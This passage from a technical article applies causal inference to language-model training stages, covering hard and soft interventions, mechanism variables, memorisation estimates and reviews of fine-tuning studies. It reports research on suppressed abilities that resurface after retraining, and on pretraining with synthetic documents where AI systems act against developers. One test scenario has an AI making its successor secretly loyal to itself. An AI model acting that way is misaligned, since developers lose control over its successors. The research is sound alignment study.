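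By their numbers, 48% of the whole population has heart disease, so one way of reaching medium cholesterol helps people and the other harms them. Among people who happen to have medium cholesterol the rate is 61%, because more of them have the harmful mix. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If every patient took the same drug, the measured rate might be 10%, and nothing in the results would show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 80%. Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range, averaging over the possibilities with prior probabilities, or admitting that one can't tell.

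Not every defined variable has this problem. In a second version of the example, medium cholesterol gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever kind is high, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still indeterminate.

### When equal behaviour hides different models

The running example has so far described a model by $\theta$ alone. Suppose instead that

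$$\theta=a+b$$

where $a$ is a tendency to agree and $b$ is a correction on top of it. Stage B took the model from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=-0.5$. It might have rewritten the tendency itself, which gives $a=-0.5$ and $b=0$. Or it might have left the tendency at 1 and added a correction of $-1.5$. The developer measures $p=0.378$ in both cases. Now a further stage halves $b$, perhaps because its data contain no false statements and the correction fades:

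| | $a$ | $b$ | $p$ before | New $\theta$ | $p$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency rewritten | −0.5 | 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Tendency corrected | 1 | −1.5 | 0.378 | 0.25 | 0.562 |

One model's behaviour stays the same, and the other model goes back to agreeing more often than not. Even with an exact measurement of $p$ before the further stage, the developer could not have predicted which would happen.

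Behaviour is a sufficient summary of a model for a later stage only if models that behave alike before the stage also behave alike after it. With $h$ for the function that computes behaviour and $F$ for the stage, the condition for any two models with weights $w$ and $w'$ is

$$h(w)=h(w')\ \Longrightarrow\ h(F(w))=h(F(w'))$$

Halving $b$ violates the condition, because the new log-odds, $\theta-b/2$, cannot be computed from $\theta$ alone. A stage that subtracted 0.2 from $\theta$ in any model would satisfy the condition, and both models would end up at $p=0.332$. The same measure of behaviour can therefore be a sufficient summary for one later stage but not for another. When it is insufficient, the modeller has to include more information, here the value of $b$.

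Better testing may often tell the models apart. For example, $b$ might work only on some topics or in some languages, which a larger set of prompts would expose. But in several experiments, even quite thorough tests of behaviour did not predict how models responded to further training.

### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Jain and colleagues provided early evidence of this kind in 2023. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability a model learned in pretraining. It typically adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper, that makes the ability seem lost.

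They tested this on the counting models. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the models that had learned the shortcut could no longer count a's, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. The researchers could also read the number of a's off the models' inner layers with a linear function. They then trained the models to count a's again. Models with plenty of pretraining practice on b's recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and models with very little took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and then trained on a's needed 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 updates is fairly modest. When fine-tuning used the higher learning rate and pretraining had included few b's, the inner layers held less information about the a's, so some of the old ability may have been lost.

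A second experiment, on models that write short children's stories, comes close to the table above. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write stories with features such as plot twists and then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. With one of the methods, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining was also at 12%. The researchers then trained both to write twists:

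| Updates | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

These percentages may come from very small samples. Nearly all the figures Jain and colleagues report for this experiment match counts out of 16, so 56% against 31% may mean nine stories against five. Their training curves are better evidence. On stories with twists, the loss of the fine-tuned models fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level the control models never reached.

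Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2025. They trained two "student" models to imitate the outputs of the oracle that knew no Korean. One student started as the ordinary model, which knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

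These students matched on whole output distributions, a far more detailed measure of behaviour than a single probability. They could still have differed on inputs outside the two kinds of text, and the language models had only 100 million parameters. But the experiment isolates the starting weights well, since both students imitated the same teacher. Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between, by damaging a model's weights $w$ before the imitation began:

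$$w_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ scales them, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The teacher was a model that had only learned to suppress the unwanted ability, and the student was a damaged copy of it. With a larger $\alpha$, the copy takes more compute to repair but resists relearning the ability more strongly.

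More recent work found the same thing in a pipeline closer to ordinary training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) started from one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Six branches differed only in the next and final 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were safety data in one branch and generic web text in another. All branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same further post-training, with three seeds. Checkpoints that matched on instruction following, refusals and capability after fine-tuning still differed in how much their refusal rates dropped during the later stage, so these standard checks did not detect a difference caused by about 1% of the pretraining data.

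Hidden differences can also be specific. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on documents that described certain behaviours, then trained it to show one of them. In one case, training the model to adopt a rubber-duck style also led it to recommend whisky. No document described these two behaviours together, but each appeared alongside a third behaviour, that of discouraging friendships. Training on unrelated behaviours did not bring out the hidden one in the same way. A developer who checks a model by fine-tuning it on one dataset could therefore miss such a link, and *Behavioral Couplings* suggests testing under a range of fine-tuning conditions.

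Whether a stage rewrites a tendency or covers it up may depend on the type of training. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) examines two failures, repetition and sycophancy, by tracking the internal activity associated with each through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the inherited internal structure, whereas reward optimisation changed behaviour but left most of that structure in place. This is in tension with Jain and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning rarely does more than add a wrapper, since their fine-tuning was supervised. The two works don't contradict each other outright, because they measure different things in very different models. For the running example, the newer result makes it somewhat more plausible that stage B, as preference training, added a correction without changing the tendency, although a pattern across other models is weak evidence about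 this one.

Similar behaviour also does not imply similar training, as the student models of Lee and colleagues illustrate. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that two models must behave alike if they fit sufficiently similar target distributions well enough and the test prompts are not too rare in training. But it acknowledges that its analysis of model outputs does not identify what in training made models converge.

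For a claim about the running example, the four choices compare as follows:

| Variable | Who can set it | What it leaves out | A conclusion it supports | A conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer, or outsiders with the data, code and compute | The objective and the starting weights | Replacing these examples in stage A lowers $p$ in this recipe | These examples make any model agreeable |
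| Objective | The developer | The rule or goal the model learns | Rewarding accuracy instead of approval lowers $p$ | The model now has accuracy as its goal |
| Weights | Anyone who has them | Which data and objective produced them | Changing these weights lowers $p$ | Stage A gave these weights their values |
| Behaviour | Nobody directly, only through weights or prompts | Differences between models that behave alike | $p$ was lower after stage B than before it | Two models with the same $p$ will respond alike to the next stage |

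## Writing the stage as a hard intervention

A developer chooses the data and objective of a stage, and training produces the weights and behaviour. In the notation of the do-operator, $do(D=d)$ describes an action the developer can take, which is to train on dataset $d$. Writing the stage as $do(\theta=-0.5)$ instead treats a result of training as an intervention, which assumes that earlier stages made no difference to that result.

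### Fixing the recipe

With $W_0$ for the pretrained weights, the causal model of stages A and B is

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_A &:= F(W_0,D_A,J_A,U_A)\\
W_B &:= F(W_A,D_B,J_B,U_B)\\
Y &:= h(W_B,x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The intervention $do(D_B=d)$ replaces whatever normally determines stage B's data with the fixed dataset $d$, and $do(J_B=r)$ replaces whatever normally determines its objective with a reward function $r$. Both interventions leave the equation for $W_B$ unchanged, so the new weights still depend on $W_A$ and stage A can still affect the final behaviour. Skipping stage A is also a hard intervention on the recipe, because it sets the number of updates to zero, which gives $W_A=W_0$.

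A hard intervention removes the model's influence on its own training recipe. The Olmo 3 team's filter on reinforcement learning prompts is an example of that influence. Giving every starting checkpoint the same list of prompts would be a hard intervention on the prompts, whereas the team's four-way comparison fixed the filtering rule and let the prompts vary. A developer who uses on-policy training, in which the model trains on its own outputs, can fix the prompts but not the responses.

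An experimenter can also randomise the recipe. If a coin decides which models train on $d$ and which on another dataset $d'$, nothing about a model can influence which dataset it gets, and the gap between the two group averages is an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(D_B=d)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(D_B=d')]$$

Randomly assigning recipes to runs is hardly necessary when every run starts from a copy of the same checkpoint, because the runs then differ only in the recipe and the randomness of training.

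### Fixing the result

People often describe a training stage by where it left the model, as in "preference training brought agreement down to 38%". That is fine as a description of one run, but it becomes a strong assumption when people use it as the causal model of the stage to work out what would have happened otherwise.

In the running example, the log-odds of agreement before stage B are $\theta_A=1$ if the developer ran stage A and $\theta_A=0$ if not. Suppose that stage B computes the new log-odds from the old ones with some function $f$, so that $\theta_B:=f(\theta_A)$. The observed run gives $f(1)=-0.5$, and the missing $p(0,1)$ depends on $f(0)$. The hard intervention on the result is

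$$do(\theta_B=-0.5):\quad \text{replace } \theta_B:=f(\theta_A) \text{ with } \theta_B:=-0.5$$

| | $\theta$ before stage B | $\theta$ after stage B | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Stage A skipped | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

So $p(0,1)=0.378$, and the effect of stage A on the finished model is exactly zero. Because the intervention cuts the arrow from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$, a model that entered stage B at $\theta=5$, agreeing with 99.3% of false statements, would also leave it at 0.378. The account fits the observed run perfectly, but the developer tried only one starting point, so the run provides no evidence that the account holds for others.

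A hard intervention is the right model in some cases, such as loading a saved checkpoint. If the developer skips stage A and then loads the weights saved at the end of the original run, the model agrees with probability 0.378 whatever its weights were before. But here the developer loads weights instead of running stage B, and those weights come from a run that included stage A. Skipping stage A therefore has zero effect only because loading overwrites the earlier weights.

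Another case is a stage that trains for so long, or so forcefully, that it erases the influence of its starting point (the case $\rho=0$ below). The balanced second round of supervised fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues ran comes close, but their balanced round of DPO does not, so we can't assume this happens just because a stage is long or comes last. A stage can also erase the influence of the starting behaviour but not that of the starting weights, as happened with the student model of Lee and colleagues that quickly relearned Korean.

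Deliberately fixing the result can also help show whether an earlier stage has effects that don't go through the measured behaviour. A researcher would bring two models with different histories to the same $\theta$, train both further in the same way and compare them, roughly as Lee and colleagues did.

Fixing the result is probably the wrong way to model most training stages, though. If reinforcement learning had set Olmo 3's score to 74.1, skipping DPO beforehand would not have changed the score. When the team ran reinforcement learning without DPO, the score was 71.9.

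### Training on one text at one step

A hard intervention on the data can be as small as leaving out one text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. They write $G(x)$ for the training step at which the text $x$ was used, with $G(x)=\infty$ for a held-out text that the model never trained on. $Y_c(x;g)$ is the log-likelihood of $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if the model trains on $x$ at step $g$. The memorisation of one text is then

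$$\tau_{x,c}=Y_c(x;g)-Y_c(x;\infty)$$

As with the effect of a whole stage, nobody observes the second term. Lesci and colleagues therefore settle for the average over all texts used at the same step:

$$\tau_{g,c}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(x;g)-Y_c(x;\infty)\mid G(x)=g\big]$$

Researchers previously estimated memorisation by training many models, some with a given text and some without it, and averaging over the runs. This measures how much an architecture tends to memorise, whereas $\tau_{g,c}$ is defined for one particular model.

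The obvious way to estimate $\tau_{g,c}$ without retraining is to compare texts from the batch with held-out texts at checkpoint $c$. This works if both come from the same distribution, as they do when a developer shuffles one collection and sets part of it aside. It goes wrong if the batch happened to be easier to predict in the first place. Lesci and colleagues use a method from econometrics, difference-in-differences, that allows for such a gap:

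$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood of the batch at checkpoint $c$, and $\bar Y_{g-1}(g)$ is its average just before the model trained on it. The terms with $\infty$ are the same averages for the held-out texts. With some invented numbers:

| | Just before step $g$ | At checkpoint $c$ | Change |
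|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used at step $g$ | −60 | −50 | +10 |
| Held-out texts | −64 | −58 | +6 |

The log-likelihood of the batch rose by 10. That of the held-out texts, which the model never trained on, rose by 6 because the model got better at predicting text in general. The estimate of memorisation is therefore 4. Comparing the batch with the held-out texts at checkpoint $c$ alone would have given 8, because the batch's log-likelihood was already 4 higher before the model trained on it.

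The estimate depends on two assumptions. **Parallel trends** means that without training on the batch, its average log-likelihood would have changed by as much as that of the held-out texts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(x;\infty)-Y_{g-1}(x;\infty)\mid G(x)=g\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(x;\infty)-Y_{g-1}(x;\infty)\mid G(x)=\infty\big]$$

In the example, the batch would have gone from −60 to −54. If it would instead have risen to −53, perhaps because the model was getting better at that kind of text at the time, the true effect is 3. The assumption is weaker than requiring the two groups to come from the same distribution, because the groups can differ in level as long as they change by the same amount.

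**No anticipation** means that training on a batch has no effect before it happens:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{g-1}(x;g)\mid G(x)=g\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{g-1}(x;\infty)\mid G(x)=g\big]$$

This lets us use the measured −60 as the score the batch would have had at that point if the model had not trained on it. The substitution fails if the model has already trained on the same text, even though an update cannot change an earlier checkpoint. On a second pass through the data, the "before" measurement would include whatever the model memorised on the first.

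Subtracting the earlier measurement also makes the estimate less noisy, provided that a text's log-likelihoods before and after the stage are well correlated. If all the outcomes have the same variance and the correlation is 0.9, the estimate has a fifth of the variance of the plain comparison. If the correlation is below 0.5, the subtraction increases the variance.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a suite of eight open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. Since the suite has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, they treated all the sequences between two checkpoints as one batch. They found that:

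- Models memorised a batch more strongly right after training on it if it came early in training than if it came late.
- Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It faded over the following steps and levelled off after about 25,000 of them. The smallest model had no lasting memorisation.
- At the end of the first pass, the models had forgotten many of the batches, and the last batches were the ones they remembered best.
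- The pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion quite well.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains why a batch's position in training affects how well it is memorised. A high rate early on writes a batch strongly into the weights but also overwrites what came before, and a low rate at the end does less of both. This is plausible, but the data can't really establish it, because the learning rate depended on the step in all of these runs and nobody varied it while holding a batch's position fixed. An earlier analysis of Pythia found that position made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different metrics and statistics.

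This method does not work for whole stages. It works from a single run because the run contains both treated and untreated texts, and random shuffling determined which was which. In the running example, all of the model's answers come from the same weights, which stage A changed, so no part of the model was left untreated. The developer would have to find some other behaviour that stage A did not affect and that would have moved in parallel with agreement during stage B, and that choice seems hard to defend.

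### Changing what a model reads about AI

Somebody who wants to know the effect of a whole dataset on the finished model therefore usually has to train more than one model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did so at a fairly large scale. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with about 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining:

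- The **unfiltered** model trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the **filtered** model, a blocklist removed most documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other documents from the same collection, repeated, took their place.
- The **misalignment** model trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes.
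- The **alignment** model trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely modelled on the Olmo 3 recipe. In the notation above, this is $do(D=d)$ on pretraining for four values of $d$, with the later recipes held fixed.

The test was a set of 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one of them, an AI system is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Tice and colleagues generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions, and the models chose the misaligned action on them at these rates:

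| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misalignment | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Alignment | 9.2% | 13.2% |

Comparing the models within a column is safer than following one model along its row, because the prompts were worded differently before and after post-training. For example, when the prompt began by telling the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the unfiltered model's rate was 41.0% instead of 34.9%.

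The extra alignment documents lowered the rate by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it. On the 1,503 questions without any matching documents, the alignment model also had a much lower rate than the unfiltered one after post-training (9.6% against 29.2%), so it hadn't just memorised the answers. If post-training had set the models' behaviour to a fixed value, all four rates in the right-hand column would be the same. They range from 13.2% to 34.9%, which is strong evidence against writing this post-training as a hard intervention on behaviour.

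The misalignment documents raised the rate by 6.1 points before post-training, but after post-training the model's rate was 8.0 points below the unfiltered model's. The same intervention on pretraining therefore has effects of opposite sign before and after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but they did not test this.

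In another version, the misalignment documents appeared only during midtraining. That model chose the misaligned action 67.2% of the time before post-training and 44.6% after it, 9.7 points above the unfiltered model. It was trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents, so the two versions differ in amount as well as timing. A claim about the effect of "misalignment data in pretraining" needs to specify both the amount and the timing.

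These differences may not all be effects of the documents. The filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so filtering did not shorten its training. The misalignment and alignment models trained on about 1% more text than the unfiltered model, and in a different order. They are better matched to each other, since each got about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, and they still differed by 13.7 points after post-training. The bigger worry is that Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, since a run cost them about $35,000. Their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt but not different training seeds. It would be surprising if the seed alone produced a gap of 21.7 points. But it could easily have produced the 4.1-point drop from filtering measured after post-training, and perhaps also the reversal for the misalignment documents.

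These effects are also specific to the later stages that Tice and colleagues chose, which did not include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that neither Tice and colleagues nor anyone before them had tested whether such effects last through the reasoning training that the most capable models get. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one group has since found that the effects of similar documents can persist through reinforcement learning, and another has found that they tend to disappear through reasoning post-training. Both findings could be right if the two groups trained the later stages differently.

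### Why comparing released models does not fix the recipe

Tice and colleagues also gave their questions to some released models. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for their own unfiltered model. The two models had very similar fine-tuning and DPO data, but Olmo 3 saw about ten times as much pretraining text, and its training ended with reinforcement learning. Either of these differences, or better pretraining data, could explain some or all of the 19.7-point gap.

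Released models from well-funded developers tend to have a stronger base model, better data, more careful graders and a longer post-training pipeline, all at once. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r]$ is not the same as $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(R=r)]$, where $R$ is the recipe of the stage in question.

A partial remedy is to compare only models that share a base model. If the base model $M$ is the only confounder, then

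$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(R=r)]=\sum_m P(M=m)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r,M=m]$$

In the population of strong and weak models from the background section, the stage added 5 points but the raw gap was 17. Strong models average 75 with the stage and 70 without it, and weak models average 55 with it and 50 without it. Half of the models are strong, so the formula gives 65 with the stage and 60 without it, a difference of 5 points, which is correct.

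The remedy requires that, for each base model, some of the models built on it went through the stage and some did not. Official releases often don't meet this requirement, because a developer may publish only one finished model for each base. Public leaderboards are more useful, since many people fine-tune the same popular bases and submit the results.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used such a leaderboard, with over 1,500 models and six benchmarks, to study which abilities of a model improve which others. The base model is a confounder here too, since a fine-tuned model may be good at both following instructions and mathematics just because its base was strong. They therefore grouped the models by base and assumed that within each group, a few hidden abilities influence each other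 linearly. They allowed the strength of each influence to differ between bases, but assumed that the abilities combine into benchmark scores in the same way for all of them.

For four popular base models from the Llama and Qwen families, three hidden abilities were enough to describe the scores well. General reasoning influenced instruction-following, which in turn influenced mathematics. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the general reasoning factor became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following, but the link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. So even after they controlled for the base model, part of the result depended on which base models they included.

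Controlling for the base model doesn't remove differences between the teams that fine-tune it. Suppose that in the population of strong and weak models, the teams that used the stage also cleaned their data more carefully, which added 3 points. The gap within each group of models would then be 8 points, and so would the adjusted estimate, although the stage itself still adds only 5. Leaderboards don't usually record how carefully teams clean their data.

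In a small follow-up experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on about 500 examples of instruction-following, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose noticeably. They take this as a sign that some of the gains in mathematics after post-training come from following instructions better rather than from better mathematics. However, they set the training data, not the ability to follow instructions. The examples might have raised the scores in some other way, for instance by getting the models used to a certain answer format. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this fine-tuning data helps with mathematics than that instruction-following does.

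## Writing the stage as a soft intervention that changes a mechanism

Most training stages change a model without erasing everything that earlier stages did to it. The causal model of such a stage needs an equation that keeps the old weights as an input. If the developer skips stage B, the weights stay as they are. Running the stage replaces that rule with another:

$$W_B:=W_A\quad\longrightarrow\quad W_B:=F(W_A,D_B,J_B,U_B)$$

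This is a soft intervention on the weights, because $W_A$ still appears on the right-hand side.

The same stage can also be written at the level of outputs. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This conditional distribution is the model's policy. If $P(x)$ is the distribution of prompts, stage B changes one of two factors:

$$P(x)\,\pi_A(y\mid x)\quad\longrightarrow\quad P(x)\,\pi_B(y\mid x)$$

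Suppose users assert something false in 30% of conversations and something true in the rest, and the model agrees with 95% of the true statements both before and after stage B. Its agreement rate across all statements then falls from 88.4% before the stage to 77.8% after it. The stage changes how the answers depend on the prompts but doesn't remove that dependence.

Calling a stage a soft intervention doesn't determine what would have happened without an earlier stage. In the running example, the functions $f(\theta)=\theta-1.5$ and $f(\theta)=-0.5\,\theta$ both produce the observed change from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=-0.5$. But from $\theta=0$, the first leads to $-1.5$ and the second to $0$, so the missing $p(0,1)$ would be 0.182 under the first and 0.500 under the second. We need a reason to prefer one function over the others.

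### Mechanism variables

It helps to give the rule a variable of its own. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add to every variable $V$ in a causal model an extra parent $M_V$, the mechanism variable, whose value says which conditional distribution $V$ follows. They call the original variables object-level variables and the extended model a mechanised one. Its distribution is

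$$P(v\mid m)=\prod_V P(v\mid \text{pa}_V,m_V)$$

where $\text{pa}_V$ stands for the values of $V$'s ordinary causes. Kenton and colleagues, who use the same construction, note that other researchers call these variables regime indicators or parameter variables.

For a language model, let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the answer and $M_Y$ the policy. Setting $M_Y$ to $\pi_B$ is a hard intervention on $M_Y$, since it fixes the variable's value. The joint distribution of prompts and answers becomes $P(x)\,\pi_B(y\mid x)$, the same as under a soft intervention that replaces the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. A hard intervention on a mechanism variable is therefore a soft intervention on the variable it governs. A hard intervention on $Y$ itself would make the model give the same answer to every prompt.

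There is a trap here for anyone who models a training stage. Writing stage B as $do(M_Y=\pi_B)$ does keep the arrow from prompts to answers, but it cuts the arrow from the old policy to the new one. If the developer had skipped stage A, the model would still end up with $\pi_B$ and agree with probability 0.378. This is the hard intervention on the result again, one level up. To let stage A matter, the new policy has to depend on the old one:

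$$M_Y^{B}:=G(M_Y^{A},R_B)$$

Here $R_B$ is the recipe of stage B. The stage is then a soft intervention on both the mechanism variable and the answers, and a hard intervention only on the recipe.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, show that four basic operations are enough to build any intervention on a mechanised model. The examples from language models are invented:

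- Fixing an object-level variable gives it a new distribution or a constant value, as when a developer hard-codes the reply to certain prompts.
- Fixing a mechanism variable changes the rule behind it, as when a developer loads another checkpoint.
- Adding an object-level variable could mean putting a filter between the model and the user.
- Removing an object-level variable could mean taking that filter out again.

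Each operation is a valid intervention, and every valid intervention breaks down into a sequence of them. Fixing an object-level variable is a removal followed by an addition, but the list includes it separately for convenience. The list helps check what a supposed training effect consists of. If a company releases a newly trained model together with a new output filter, users see the combined effect of changing a mechanism and adding a variable, but only the change of mechanism is an effect of training.

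### Before and after the policy is fixed

A change in a model's environment can have different effects depending on whether it comes before or after training fixes the policy. Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which an agent knows about when it chooses its policy, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for it to adapt.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so a mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$. Suppose the two probabilities are then swapped. If the mouse's policy is fixed, it keeps going right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. If the mouse can learn from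 repeated trials after the swap, it starts going left and finds the cheese 70% of the time again.

A policy still being trained with reinforcement learning is like the mouse that can still learn, while a finished policy is generally like the mouse that can't. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat an intervention on a mechanism variable as a change that holds in every training episode, and an intervention on an object-level variable as a change in a single episode after learning has finished.

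The question "what would the model do if people preferred to be corrected?" is ambiguous in the same way. If people's preferences change before stage B and the raters share them, the training signal changes and so does the model. If the preferences change after release, the model still agrees with 37.8% of false statements, and only people's satisfaction with it changes.

The rule that a hard intervention on a mechanism variable equals a soft one on the variable it governs can fail when there are several agents. Hammond and colleagues show this with a standard example from economics. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, seeing only the worker's education. The job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. In one equilibrium, the firm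 rejects everyone without a degree, so everyone gets a degree and the worker's average payoff is 3.5.

Suppose a lottery now sends only half of the workers to university. If we change just the workers' decisions, the firm keeps its old rule, half of the workers get no job, and the workers' average payoff falls to 1.75. If we instead set the workers' decision rule and let the firm find out before it chooses its own rule, the firm hires everyone, because a random worker is worth hiring on average, and the workers' average payoff is 4.25. The second intervention also changes the firm's rule, through an arrow from the workers' mechanism variable to the firm's. Hammond and colleagues consider the two kinds of intervention essentially equivalent when there is only one agent and it meets a technical condition on what it remembers.

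Training pipelines can also have such arrows. When the pipeline uses a learned reward model, the language model's policy depends on the reward model's scoring rule, so intervening on that rule before training also changes the policy. Treating a stage as a change to one mechanism assumes that the others stay the same, which is an empirical claim about the pipeline.

Some parts of a training pipeline can adapt to a change that comes too late for other parts. Hammond and colleagues cover interventions that either all agents or no agents can adapt to, and Mishra and colleagues extend the framework to interventions that only some agents can adapt to. They prove that one can always order the basic operations so that each agent chooses its policy when exactly the changes it knows about have been made. For example, a developer might add medical questions to the prompts after training the reward model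 but before reinforcement learning. The language model adapts to the new questions, but the reward model grades the answers by a rule it learned before the questions were added. To predict the result, one has to fix the reward model's rule, then change the prompts, then work out the language model's new policy.

### A stage with a closed form

For most stages nobody can write down $G$, the function from the old policy to the new one. An exception is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, provided that training reaches its optimum. For each prompt $x$, such a stage maximises

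$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of the stage. For stage B in the actual run, $\pi_0$ is the policy after stage A. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it.

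To find the maximum, define a candidate policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

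$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

In the running example, suppose that there are only two possible answers to a false statement, agreeing and correcting. Dividing their probabilities under $\pi^*$ makes $Z$ cancel as well, and taking the logarithm gives

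$$\theta_B=\theta_A+\frac{r(\text{agree})-r(\text{correct})}{\beta}$$

The stage adds the same amount to the log-odds of agreement wherever the model starts. If agreeing earns 0.3 less reward than correcting and $\beta=0.2$, the shift is $-0.3/0.2=-1.5$:

| | $\theta$ before stage B | $\theta$ after stage B | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Stage A skipped | 0 | −1.5 | 0.182 |

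The first row matches the observed run, as it did when we wrote the stage as a hard intervention on the result, but the second row has changed. Without stage A, the finished model would have agreed with 18.2% of false statements instead of 37.8%, so stage A causes roughly half of the agreement that remains. Its effect in log-odds is 1 both straight after stage A and at the end of training, so stage B hasn't removed any of it.

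The formula also gives the effect of a pre-policy change. In the earlier example, raters who reward agreement raised $p$ from 0.731 to 0.850, which corresponds to a reward difference of about $+0.147$ at the same $\beta$. With those raters and no stage A, the model would end at $p=0.676$.

### Preference pairs and example answers

Stage B is preference training, and the same optimum applies to DPO, although that method never computes a reward. For a pair with better response $y_w$ and worse response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

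$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With only two possible answers, the expression in brackets is $\beta(\theta-\theta_A)$ when the raters prefer agreement, and minus that when they prefer the correction. If they prefer agreement in a share $s$ of the pairs, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta(\theta-\theta_A))=s$, and therefore

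$$\theta_B=\theta_A+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

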